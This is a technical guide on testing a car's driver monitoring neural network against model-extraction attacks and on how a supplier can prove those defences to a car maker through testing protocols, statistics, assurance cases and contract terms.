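| Outputs | Confidence scores for three driver states |
| Architecture | Unknown to the attacker |
| Starting models | Any public model |
| Query budget | 10,000, including answers used to check the copy |
| Knowledge of the defence | Design and settings, but no secret keys |

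The test should target the production model in the form that runs on the ECU. Researchers usually attack models they trained themselves, which tend to be less accurate. *SECURITYNET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) collected 910 public image classifiers and found that attacks and defences can perform very differently on these than on researchers' own models. Its public CIFAR-100 models averaged 78.5% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for the targets in well-known attack papers.

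The baseline matters because an attacker with good data may hardly need the target. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) describes earlier work in which extraction succeeded only when the attacker's data resembled the real training data. It also points out that, in the limit, a victim can do little to stop extraction. A test can therefore support a claim about a particular attacker and budget, but never a claim that nobody can copy the model.

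Evidence from language models shows why testing against one attack isn't enough. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, ran six attacks under matched conditions, with 1,000 queries each. Two of the attacks produced copies with almost the same accuracy, 61.1%, but their similarity to the target's answers differed widely (0.34 and 0.07 on the study's scale). One defence clearly weakened one attack but barely affected two others. Query detectors caught an attack that generated its own questions but largely missed one that drew ordinary questions from a fixed collection, so a supplier who tested only the first kind would have overestimated the detectors.

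### What adapting means in practice

Chen and colleagues define an adaptive attacker as one who knows the defence and tries to recover the original scores from the altered ones. That definition is too narrow for a car, so the tester should also try ignoring the scores and training on labels alone, averaging the answers to neighbouring frames, and spreading queries over several identities. If the defence removes gaze angles from the vehicle network, the tester should check whether a diagnostic function still provides them.

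Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this kind of testing, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. The supplier therefore needs a person to study its particular defence, preferably someone who didn't build it. The test record should say how long that person worked and what they tried, since two months without success is stronger evidence of resistance than two days.

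An attacker may also want only part of the model. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an experiment in which substitute models did better with the same number of queries when they copied only some of the target's classes. Someone who wants only the phone-use detector could therefore succeed with fewer queries than a test of the whole driver monitoring system suggests, so the tester should attack valuable functions separately.

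### A worked example

Suppose the tester follows this protocol with 10,000 queries and gets these illustrative results:

| Model | Fidelity | Gain from queries |
|---|---|---|
| No-query baseline | 81% | – |
| Best copy, defence off | 93% | 12 points |
| Best copy, defence on, after adapting | 85% | 4 points |

The defence removes 8 of the 12 points of agreement that the attacker would otherwise gain from queries. Reporting only the 85% agreement would make the defence look almost useless, because the attacker could reach most of that figure without querying the target.

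The 4-point gain is an estimate from a limited number of pictures. If the tester measures each fidelity on its own set of 2,000 independent images, the 95% margin for the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times 0.15}{2000}+\frac{0.81\times 0.19}{2000}}\approx 0.023,$$

or about 2.3 points. The true gain is plausibly anywhere from 1.7 to 6.3 points. Queries still seem to help the attacker, but the test doesn't show precisely how much.

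Testing the copy and the baseline on the same 2,000 images can narrow the margin of error. Suppose the copy agrees with the target on 140 images where the baseline doesn't, and the baseline agrees on 60 where the copy doesn't. The gain is still 80 images, or 4 points, but its margin of error falls to about 1.4 points because the other 1,800 images don't affect the difference.

Neither margin accounts for chance in training. Repeating the same attack with a different random start or different queries gives a slightly different copy, so the tester should run each attack several times. The best score from twenty attacks is partly luck, so a tester who keeps only that copy should measure it again on fresh images.

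A single budget shows only one point on the curve. The complete results might look like this:

| Queries | Fidelity, defence off | Fidelity, defence on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 82% |
| 3,000 | 89% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 85% |
| 30,000 | 94% | 89% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 93% |

In this example, the defence forces the attacker to send ten times as many queries to reach the same fidelity. Whether that helps depends on the attack route. An attacker who can inject 10,800 different pictures an hour needs about nine hours to send 100,000 queries instead of about one hour to send 10,000, and that delay is too short to be much of a deterrent. If each query to a backend needs a scarce vehicle identity, the same defence could extend a ten-day campaign to more than three months.

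The curve also shows whether an alarm comes in time. If a detector stops the attack on an otherwise undefended model after 1,000 queries, the attacker keeps a copy with 85% fidelity. If it takes 10,000 queries, the alarm comes too late to protect the model, though it is still useful as legal evidence. The tester should run the same detector on recordings of normal use, including repairs and replaced ECUs, and report false alarms per vehicle per year.

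Testers should separately measure how much a defence degrades the driver monitoring system (DMS) itself, preferably with the warning tests that the system has to pass anyway. Ullah and Khojasteh describe a defence, adapted from language models, that reduced the accuracy of a copied CIFAR-100 classifier by 5.9 points but reduced the original's accuracy by 12.2 points. For a DMS, even a defence that harms the copy more than the original isn't good enough if it delays a required warning.

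### Why frames from the same drivers count for less

The 2.3-point margin is valid only if every image is independent, but cabin recordings contain long runs of similar frames. If a copy misreads one driver's eyes because of heavy glasses, it will probably misread them in the next hundred frames too, so those frames provide much less evidence than frames of a hundred different drivers.

A common approximation for the effective number of images is

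$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of frames, $m$ is the number per driver and $\rho$ measures how alike the results for one driver are. At $\rho=0$ every frame counts in full, and at $\rho=1$ each driver counts only once. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the adjusted error as a sliding scale between these extremes.

The table applies the formula to the 4-point gain, assuming different drivers for each measurement.

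| Test set for each measurement | $\rho$ | Effective images | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 drivers, 1 frame each | – | 2,000 | 2.3 points |
| 200 drivers, 10 frames each | 0.05 | 1,379 | 2.8 points |
| 20 drivers, 100 frames each | 0.01 | 1,005 | 3.3 points |
| 20 drivers, 100 frames each | 0.05 | 336 | 5.7 points |
| 20 drivers, 1,000 frames each | 0.05 | 393 | 5.2 points |

With 20 drivers and a $\rho$ of only 0.05, the margin exceeds the gain, so the test can't show whether queries helped the attacker. Recording ten times as many frames of the same people barely narrows the margin, so the supplier should spend the money on recording more drivers.

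The tester can avoid estimating $\rho$ by having software draw whole drivers at random from the test set, with repeats, recalculate the gain, and do this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the range. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups this way. Twenty drivers are still too few for much confidence in the range. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual margins of error for fewer than a few hundred data points, and for grouped data it singles out a Bayesian method that models the groups explicitly.

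The drivers in the test set must not appear in the attacker's queries. Otherwise the copied model may do well because it has already learned their faces, and the result will be weak evidence of how well it works on new drivers.

### Gaze angles and warnings

Oliynyk and colleagues expect their recommendations to carry over to other kinds of model, but the measures of success have to change. For gaze, the tester can use the average angle mentioned earlier. If $u_i$ and $\hat u_i$ are arrows of length 1 that point where the target and the copy think the driver is looking, this is

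$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\arccos(u_i\cdot\hat u_i).$$

Suppose the no-query baseline differs from the target by 6.0 degrees on average, the undefended copy by 2.5 and the defended copy by 4.5. Queries bring the attacker 3.5 degrees closer without the defence and 1.5 degrees closer with it. The tester should also check how much the target's answer changes between nearly identical frames. If it changes by a degree, a copy that differs from the target by 1.2 degrees on average is already close to perfect.

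The tester should remove any constant offset before calculating the result, using only data the attacker would have. A copy whose gaze estimates are always 4 degrees too far left seems poor by this measure, but an attacker could correct it with one calibration. An average can also hide large errors on a few drivers, so the report should include the share of frames where the two models' estimates differ by more than, say, 5 degrees. Little published guidance exists on what counts as a good result here. *Model Privacy* tests four kinds of learner, including polynomial and kernel regression, but a supplier has to set its own limits for gaze.

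Warnings need a measure based on events. Take an illustrative hour with 20 warnings of two seconds each. A copy that never warns agrees with the target for 98.9% of the hour, yet it has learned nothing useful. A better method is to play the same recordings to both systems and pair up warnings that start within half a second of each other. If the copy gives 21 warnings and 18 pair up, it has missed 2 and added 3. The agreement is then

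$$\frac{18}{18+2+3}=78\%.$$

The tester should also record how far apart in time the paired warnings start. The baseline will be high if most of the recordings show drivers staring at their laps, since any competent DMS warns about that. Glances near the edge of the warning zone, or almost long enough to trigger a warning, are more useful for detecting copying. The tester should group each driver's warnings together when calculating the margin.

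Fidelity on driver states can be similarly misleading when one state is much more common than the others. If 90% of test frames show an attentive driver and the target labels them correctly, a program that always answers "attentive" has at least 90% fidelity. Reporting fidelity separately for each state, or weighting the states equally, keeps high fidelity on common states from masking failures on rare ones.

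### Can the copy help fool the original?

A copy with low fidelity can still help an attacker prepare inputs that fool the target, as the traffic-sign experiments showed. *PINCH* (Hackett, Trawicki and colleagues, 2022) reports that even partly successful copies helped reconstruct representative training images. The tester therefore has to try the follow-up attack, because its success can't be inferred from the copy's fidelity.

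Published rates are a poor guide because researchers measure them differently. Oliynyk and colleagues list 12 papers in which the largest permitted change to a picture ranges from 0.01 to 0.90. Larger changes generally fool the target model more often, so the permitted change can affect the rate more than the method of copying does.

A supplier should decide in advance how much each picture may be altered, then measure what share of the altered pictures that fool the copy also fool the target. It should then repeat the attack using the no-query baseline in place of the copy. If 40% of the pictures made with the copy fool the target DMS, and 35% of those made with the baseline do, copying the model added only 5 percentage points. The supplier would have a robustness problem that protecting the model from extraction can't solve.

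An attack that makes the DMS classify a distracted driver as attentive is more dangerous than one that causes a false warning, so the tester should count the two separately. After a successful digital test, the tester should try a physical version, such as patterned glasses under the infrared lamp. If the physical version fails, the tester should still record the digital success, because a later attacker may find a better pattern.

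### Setting a pass mark

A supplier can compare the cost of copying the model with the cost of building one. Oliynyk and colleagues consider the cost of creating a model from scratch an open question, and published figures for the cost of queries leave out the work of training and tuning a copy. A supplier is better placed than a researcher to make the comparison because it knows its own costs.

A useful measure is how much money a rival saves by querying the model. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival would spend €1.5 million to match the model's quality without querying it, €0.9 million by querying an undefended version and €1.4 million by querying a defended one. The defence cuts the saving from €600,000 to €100,000, and the remaining €100,000 may not be worth the legal risk. Real figures would be rough. The method is also of little use for assessing the threat from someone who wants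 to fool the system, because that person doesn't have to build a product.

A limit on an attack's gain at a stated query budget is easier to test. The supplier and car maker might agree that no tested attack may gain more than 5 points over the baseline with 10,000 queries. They should apply the limit to the upper end of the uncertainty range, not to the measured gain. In the worked example, the measured gain is 4 points but the true gain could be 6.3, so the test doesn't establish that the model meets the limit. With separate test sets, the supplier would need about 10,800 independent images per measurement to reduce the margin of error to one point.

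A limit in points can also be too easy to meet. If the baseline already has 96% fidelity, queries can add at most 4 points, so every model passes a 5-point limit. The supplier should then set the limit on difficult recordings, where independent systems disagree more often.

The query budget should reflect the attacker's access, not be chosen so that the model passes. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a survey in which some practitioners allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries to their deployed models, but someone who owns the car has no such limit. For a DMS, the supplier should test until more queries stop helping the attacker, or explain what prevents an attacker from making that many. The agreement also needs limits on false alarms and lost DMS performance, since a defence could otherwise pass by making the product worse.

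This test doesn't cover theft of the model file, so the results should sit beside those for the ECU and the update package.

### Tools available in 2026

Free tools cover parts of this work, though none of the following was built for driver monitoring. The most recent, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, includes code for attacks and defences but tests language models. PINCH automates attacks on image models, including two attacks that infer a model's architecture from traces of its computation. Its developers ran it on 21 architectures. SecurityNet offers public classifiers to practise on. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) mentions ML-Doctor, a framework for assessing a model's vulnerability to extraction. Zhao and colleagues maintain an online collection of papers, some with code, that includes newer attacks.

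A supplier can reuse these tools' attack loops and statistics, but has to add its own infrared recordings, gaze measures and connection to the ECU. Running a tool unchanged and finding that it fails to extract the model would be the kind of weak test the protocol is meant to avoid.

### When an update needs a new test

An OTA update can change how easy the model is to copy, even if the defence stays the same. The table gives a starting point for deciding what to retest.

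| Change in the update | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Retrained network or new architecture | Baseline, strongest attacks, ability to fool the target |
| Different numerical precision | Strongest attacks and DMS performance |
| New network signal or diagnostic function | Every attack that could use the new output |
| Changed defence or detector settings | Adaptive attacks, false alarms and warning tests |
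| Changed warning thresholds or timers | Attacks that use warnings |
| Unrelated text or icons | Nothing, if the supplier can show that the model and its outputs are unchanged |

Improving the model's accuracy is a reason to retest. More accurate targets were easier to copy in the CIFAR-10 experiments, but Zhang and colleagues found the opposite among well-trained public models. A supplier therefore can't predict whether improving its own network's accuracy will make it easier or harder to copy.

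An attacker who has already stolen the previous version of the model starts with that version instead of a public model. If the old and new versions agree on 96% of test frames, the attacker's starting fidelity is 96%, not the 81% in the worked example. The supplier should measure this agreement for every retrained release and repeat the attacks with the old model as the starting point.

Test results can also become obsolete without a software update. A newly published attack or a leaked engineering password is a reason to test again. A much better public gaze model changes the baseline and may let an attacker reach the same fidelity with fewer queries.

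A supplier can automate a small set of known attacks and run it before every release. *RADEP* (2025) describes a defence that periodically simulates attacks, logs their success and false alarms, and adjusts its detection thresholds. These simulated attacks are designed to fool the model, so a supplier would have to add attacks that train a substitute. An automated run can catch a defence that someone switched off by mistake or a signal that reappeared in production software. It won't reveal new ways around the defence, so a person still has to repeat the adaptive test after major changes, and perhaps once a year regardless.

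## How can a supplier show a car maker that the defences work without handing over the model?

A supplier that has tested its model still has to convince the car maker that the defences work. The car maker is responsible for the vehicle's approval, and an authority must refuse approval if it doesn't get enough information, so the car maker will ask for a lot of detail. The supplier has reason to withhold it, because the car maker may be developing its own DMS or may invite a rival supplier to bid for the next contract. The car maker may also distrust the supplier, since a supplier that receives fault predictions for its ECUs from the car maker's backend could use them to train a substitute for the car maker's model.

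The supplier needs evidence that the car maker can check without receiving the model. Handing over the weights, the test recordings and every answer the model gave would be the most complete proof, but it would also let the car maker run or copy the model.

### The interface agreement and the cybersecurity case

ISO/SAE 21434 requires a cybersecurity interface agreement between a customer and its supplier. According to *Yours, Mine, and Ours* (Wilson, 2022), the agreement covers contacts, activities and who is responsible for each, the documents each activity produces, rules for sharing information, milestones, and the period the agreement is in force. Wilson, an engineer at the self-driving company Motional, also assigns each document its own confidentiality level. The agreement is legally binding, so the companies should allow time for their lawyers to negotiate it.

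The cybersecurity case contains the argument that the product is secure enough. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) describes its usual structure. The writer starts with a main claim and splits it into smaller claims until evidence, such as a test result, can support each one. The writer also states the context, such as what "acceptably secure" means, and every assumption behind the argument.

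The same thesis reports a workshop at a large car maker, where 12 employees suggested uses for such cases and ten security experts then ranked the suggestions. Two of the top five uses were for the purchasing team to write the cases into supplier contracts and for the legal team to use them in court to show that the company had taken enough precautions. A supplier should therefore expect buyers and lawyers, as well as engineers, to read its case.

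The thesis *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) also presents CASCADE, a method that builds the security assurance case around the assets worth protecting and divides it into blocks that different people can work on. This division should suit a case shared between two companies, though the published trial used a headlamp, not a trained model.

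### Summaries to deliver, full documents to inspect

The German automotive industry association (VDA) proposed a practical compromise in its *Recommendation for Cyber Security Interface Agreement (CSIA), with reference to ISO/SAE 21434* (2021). The recommendation marks most documents "short as deliverable and full at location", meaning that the supplier sends a summary and the car maker can read the complete document at the supplier's site.

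| Document | What the supplier delivers | What stays at its site |
|---|---|---|
| Interface agreement | Full text | – |
| Cybersecurity specifications | Full text | – |
| Cybersecurity case | Evidence that it took suitable measures, and why the remaining risk is reasonable | Full case |
| Test reports, including penetration tests | Summary | Full reports |
| Incident response plan | Summary | Full plan |

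For a DMS, the full test report at the site can contain the list of attacks, the settings of each defence, the fidelity curves and the tester's work log. An inspector who reads it for a day may remember how a defence works, but not 100,000 of the model's answers. The report doesn't need to include the raw answers or the weights. The specifications are harder to protect because under the scheme the supplier delivers them in full, but the supplier can put the network design in a separate annex that stays at the site.

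None of the scheme's entries deals with trained models, so the two companies have to add the extraction tests themselves. UNECE's Regulation 155 lets a car maker keep supporting material out of the approval file if it opens the material for inspection and keeps it available for at least ten years after production ends. If the supplier holds that material, the contract must require the supplier to keep it for that long and show it to the approval authority.

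### Joining two risk assessments

Under the VDA scheme, the car maker is responsible for the vehicle's TARA. The supplier carries out a TARA for its component "out of context", using general assumptions about the vehicle around it. If those assumptions are wrong, even a careful analysis of the component can misjudge the risk to the car.

*Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2023) draws on industry projects and discussions at at least seven automotive companies. It found that customers and suppliers typically share the bare minimum, although an accurate rating depends on details such as the assumed surroundings and the steps of an attack. Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues recommend that the interface agreement specify what the companies will share, how they will share it and which rating method they will use.

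In Song and colleagues' 2026 model for combining the assessments, the car maker revises the supplier's impact ratings and also joins its own map of routes through the vehicle to the supplier's analysis of attacks on the ECU. The easiest route still sets the rating, but each extra step makes a route harder.

A DMS supplier may rate its engineering function as hard to reach because it expects a gateway to block the diagnostic port, but only the car maker knows whether the gateway does this. When a company passes a risk to another ECU, Song and colleagues have the car maker check that the other ECU deals with it.

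They tried the model on a virtual car and had 12 experts score it out of five. Consultants gave it an average of 4.69 and suppliers 3.87. The suppliers' lowest mark was 3.43, for efficiency. The experts judged a description rather than a real project, and none of them worked for a car maker. The model also requires more sharing than many suppliers will like. Song and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Kiening and Angermeier in which each company assesses its own part and shares only what the other needs to combine the two assessments. For a chip attack, the company could share the feasibility rating and the access required, but not the laboratory's instructions for disturbing the chip.

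### What each kind of evidence proves

| Evidence | What it can prove | What the car maker learns about the model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own report | Little on its own, but it shows which attacks the supplier says it tried | Summary results | Whether the attacks were strong and the report is honest |
| Witnessed test | These attacks gave these results on this unit | Results and test set-up | Attacks that take longer than the visit |
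| Independent laboratory | How far skilled outsiders got in a stated time | Summary results | Whether the laboratory itself might leak the model |
| Test access under quota | How far the car maker's own attack got | As many answers as the quota allows | Attacks that need more queries |
| Signed record | The results belong to this model version | A fingerprint of the model | Whether the tests were any good |
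| Process certificate | The supplier has a security process and follows it | Nothing | Whether this model resists copying |

ENX, an association that runs audit schemes for the car industry, certifies suppliers' cybersecurity management. According to ENX's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the auditor looks at a sample of products only to check that the supplier applies its processes to them. A supplier could therefore hold a valid certificate and still ship readable weights. The supplier also decides how much of the audit result each business partner can see. If the auditor finds minor faults, the supplier can get a temporary label that expires nine months after the first audit's closing meeting, so a car maker should ask whether the label it has been shown is temporary.

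An independent laboratory can give the strongest evidence, because the supplier can show the laboratory the defence's design without showing it to the car maker. The model could also leak from the laboratory, but the supplier can reduce that risk by having the laboratory's staff work at the supplier's site. Since the supplier usually pays for the test, the car maker should approve the laboratory and the scope of the test.

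The supplier can let the car maker test the defences itself with a limited number of queries, and can set that quota using its own fidelity curve. In the earlier worked example, 1,000 queries gained an attacker only 4 points of fidelity even with the defence off, so a quota of that size would reveal fairly little. The quota should cover all releases together. Successive versions answer most pictures alike, so a separate quota of 1,000 for each of four releases could add up to almost 4,000 useful queries.

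A small quota is enough to check whether the supplier's records are genuine. Suppose the supplier has recorded 100,000 test pictures with the model's answers. The car maker picks 300 at random and runs them on a production ECU. If 1% of the records were false, the chance of finding none of them would be

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.05,$$

so 300 matches would show with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the records are false. They wouldn't show that the attacker in the test was any good.

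The companies also have to agree on how much evidence is enough. A planned ISO/SAE document on "cybersecurity assurance levels" may give them a common scale, but DIN's *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026) still listed it as a draft in July 2026.

### Tying the results to one model version

A supplier could test one model and ship another, by mistake or on purpose. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, point to the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which cars ran differently during official tests. To rule this out, the supplier can calculate a fingerprint of the weights before testing begins:

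$$c = H(w\,\Vert\, r),$$

where $H$ is a standard hash function, $w$ is the model file and $r$ is a secret random number joined to it. The supplier gives $c$ to the car maker. It can't later find a different model with the same fingerprint, and the car maker can't work out the weights from $c$. Without $r$, anyone could compare the fingerprint with those of public models and see whether the supplier had used one unchanged.

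*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines cryptographic audits that check a model's accuracy or fairness without revealing the model. A dishonest provider who knew the test data in advance could build a model that scored over 99% on that data and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes examined were at least partly vulnerable. The paper's remedy is to freeze the model first, then test it on data that is independent of the model and its training.

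Extraction tests need the same precautions, although Luck and colleagues didn't study such tests. The supplier should hand over the fingerprint and the defence's settings before the laboratory chooses its drivers and attacks, so that it can't tune the defence to beat those attacks. If the supplier has seen the recordings, the laboratory shouldn't reuse them for the next release.

After the test, the laboratory signs the fingerprint together with its results. The car maker can then check whether a production ECU contains the tested model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes the necessary step for AI in general, in which a TEE calculates the fingerprint of the weights it has loaded and signs it together with a fresh random number so that nobody can replay an old reply. In a car, the update package would have to include $r$ so that the ECU could calculate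 $c$. The signing key should come from the chip maker, since a supplier that held it could sign any fingerprint.

The test can also run inside a TEE. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes "attestable audits", which let outsiders verify which model was tested, under what conditions, and that nobody altered the results. This works well for a fixed set of attacks, but less well for an adaptive tester, who has to keep changing the method.

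Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a model with a given fingerprint produced certain answers, without revealing the weights or relying on a chip's security. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it surveyed offered such proofs as a product and that research demonstrations had used small models. A DMS network is small, so the computation required may be less of an obstacle. Scaramuzza and colleagues consider occasional audits the right use for full proofs. But a proof about a model's answers can't show that no attacker will find a better way to copy it. For most suppliers, a signed test report and a fingerprint check on production ECUs will be enough.

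### A worked case for a fictional DMS

In this fictional example, a supplier delivers gaze network 4.2 to a car maker. The DMS sends gaze angles over an encrypted link to the driver-assistance ECU, which needs them to adjust emergency braking. The rest of the vehicle receives only the driver state and fault flags.

The main claim is that the risk of someone copying gaze network 4.2 is acceptable. The two companies define "acceptable" in advance to mean that no tested query attack gains more than 5 percentage points of fidelity over the no-query baseline, and that a laboratory with 60 working days obtains neither the readable weights nor a key that decrypts them.

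The case rests on three assumptions about the car maker's work:

1. Only the driver-assistance ECU can read the gaze angles, and it doesn't pass them on.
2. Workshop tools never contain engineering credentials.
3. The backend enrols only cars that the car maker has built, and cancels the credentials of scrapped ones.

The third assumption matters because the supplier encrypts the content key for every enrolled vehicle. An intruder who enrolled a fake car with a key they knew could decrypt the content key and open the package.

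The supplier splits the claim by the route an attacker could take:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Queries:** the permitted signals don't let an owner make a useful copy | An adaptive tester injected recordings, saw 100,000 driver states and gained 2 points, with an upper limit of 3.4 | Larger query budgets, better attacks |
| **File:** an owner can't read the network from the ECU | A laboratory attacked five production units for 60 days, including with voltage faults, and got neither weights nor a key | One later success would expose the network in every car |
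| **Backend:** neither staff nor intruders can open the package | The car maker's penetration test of the backend and of vehicle enrolment, and its list of people who can enrol a car | Two insiders working together, or a weakness in the cryptography |

The evidence for the backend comes from the car maker, so each company needs proof from the other. To avoid handing over a map of its servers, the car maker can likewise send a summary and let the supplier read the full report on site.

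The supplier delivers this table with the signed fingerprint and a page on each test. The page on queries gives the attacker's knowledge, the budget, the baseline and how long the tester worked. The engineers who read the full report at the supplier's site should check whether the tester tried the obvious ways around the defence, since the summary can't show that.

Someone also has to accept the remaining risk. The supplier can accept its own commercial loss, but only the car maker can decide whether the risk to people in and around the car is acceptable. If the car maker uses the DMS for hands-free driving, it should ask for a separate test of whether a copy of the model helps an attacker fool the original.

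### How one integration choice voids the result

Six months later, the car maker's workshops want an easier way to check the camera after replacing a windscreen. The car maker's engineers set the driver-assistance ECU to copy the gaze angles it receives onto the vehicle network, where a workshop tool can display them. They don't tell the supplier, because nothing in the DMS has changed.

The first assumption is now false. An owner can connect a cheap adapter to the wiring and record over 100,000 gaze readings in an hour, while collecting the tester's 100,000 driver states in a car would take about 56 hours. Although many of the gaze readings are nearly identical, they reveal far more about the network than the driver states do. The supplier's 2-point gain is still correct for the signals it tested, but it no longer applies to this car.

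The signed record doesn't reveal the problem, because the weights are the same. The fingerprint still matches, and the DMS passes every test it passed before. Including the DMS's list of output signals in the fingerprint wouldn't help either, because a different ECU publishes the angles. The car maker has to record the traffic on a complete production car before each release and compare it with the agreed list of signals.

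Once the companies notice the change, they can fix it without a new extraction test. The driver-assistance ECU can send the workshop tool only a good or bad result for the calibration. If the car maker insists on keeping the angles, the supplier has to repeat the query test with an attacker who sees them, and the model may well fail.

### Who does what

The table uses the VDA's letters: R is responsible, A approves, S supports and I is informed. The division is illustrative.

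| Activity | Supplier | Car maker | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate harm to road users | S | R | – |
| Rate the supplier's commercial loss | R | I | – |
| Set the attacker, query budget and pass mark | R | A | S |
| Keep the list of signals that anyone outside the DMS can read | A | R | I |
| Attack the model and the ECU | S | I | R |
| Fingerprint the production model | R | I | S |
| Protect packages and vehicle enrolment on the backend | A | R | – |
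| Watch for new attacks and leaked copies | R | I | – |
| Decide whether an update needs a new test | R | A | S |
| Answer the approval authority | S | R | – |

Each row has one R, because two companies that share a task can each assume the other has done it. The car maker needs to divide responsibility in a similar way within its own organisation. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Mastering Cross-Divisional Cybersecurity Risk Management in the Automotive Industry*, splitting work between engineering, production and backend divisions leads to unclear communication and risk assessments that are hard to compare. The engineers who buy the DMS may have no authority over the backend, so the agreement should name a person for each row.

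### Contract terms

**Permitted testing.** The car maker has to test its vehicles before approval, and the VDA scheme allows it to run its own penetration test. A blanket ban on reverse engineering would hinder this testing, so the contract should instead state which units the car maker may attack, how many queries it may make, who may keep the answers and when they must delete them.

The contract should forbid the car maker from training any model on the outputs of the driver monitoring system (DMS), including driver states collected from customers' cars. It should make an exception for extraction tests, because the tester has to train a substitute model to measure its fidelity to the original. The tester should delete the substitute afterwards. If the car maker is developing its own DMS, the people who see the supplier's answers shouldn't work on it. The supplier should accept the same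 ban on training models on predictions from the car maker's backend.

The supplier needs access to logs of newly enrolled vehicles, requests for content keys and the use of engineering credentials. The car maker needs logs showing who has used the supplier's build server and signing keys. Neither company needs cabin pictures or gaze histories for this.

**Incident notice.** Grimm and colleagues point out that ISO/SAE 21434 defines an incident as a situation "in the field", which may exclude events during development. Theft of the model from the supplier's build server before launch might therefore not count as an incident, so the contract should cover theft of models, keys and training recordings at any stage. They also note that the standard starts incident handling only after someone has begun to analyse a vulnerability. A copied model may turn up for sale before anyone knows how it leaked,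 so the contract should require notice soon after credible signs of a copy appear, for example within 72 hours.

The contract should say who pays for a retest, and its retest clause should cover changes to the car as well as to the DMS. The workshop function above would have triggered a retest if the clause had covered any new function that reads the gaze angles.

**End of contract.** A car maker's duties last as long as any car of the type is in use. *End of Cybersecurity*, a German position paper, therefore concludes that car makers have to run their cybersecurity management with suppliers indefinitely. ISO/SAE 21434, however, allows support to end at a defined point. Under the VDA scheme, each company tells the other if outside events reduce its ability to respond. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN negotiators are discussing a similar duty for makers of separately approved components and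 plan a working document for January 2027.

A fixed end date therefore leaves the car maker responsible for a model that it can't retrain. The supplier could deposit encrypted copies of the model and its build tools with a neutral agent, who releases them only if the supplier closes or stops support. The agent shouldn't also hold the decryption key, or a single break-in would expose everything. When the contract ends, the car maker should return its engineering samples and delete the recorded answers. Both companies should keep the test evidence for as long as the approval rules require.

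### Lower-tier suppliers and bought-in models

The DMS supplier may face the same problem as the car maker. If it buys the network that finds facial landmarks from a smaller company, which delivers it encrypted, the DMS supplier must vouch for a model it can't inspect. The VDA scheme provides for a separate interface agreement between each customer and supplier in the chain.

The agreements have to be consistent with each other. If the DMS supplier promises to tell the car maker about a theft within 72 hours, but the smaller company has ten days to report one, the DMS supplier can't keep its promise. The same applies to inspection rights. The smaller company may refuse to show its test reports to a car maker with which it has no contract, so the DMS supplier or an independent laboratory may have to read them on the car maker's behalf. The chip maker is also a lower-tier supplier, and the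 sub-claim about the file depends on the chip maker's evidence that the chip withstands voltage faults.

If the supplier built its gaze network from a public image model, the tester has to build the no-query baseline from that same model, and the supplier can claim protection only for what its own training added. That may be very little if the supplier retrained only the last layer. If the supplier licensed the starting model from a company that also serves its rivals, it should check what that company promises about keeping the weights secret.

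The car maker has good reason to ask which third-party model the network contains, since a flaw found in the original may also affect the DMS. But a would-be copier who learns the name knows where to start. The VDA scheme lists information on hardware and software components among the test reports, so the same compromise works here. The delivered summary can state that the network contains a third-party model and that the supplier has checked its licence and known flaws. The full list at the supplier's site can name the model.
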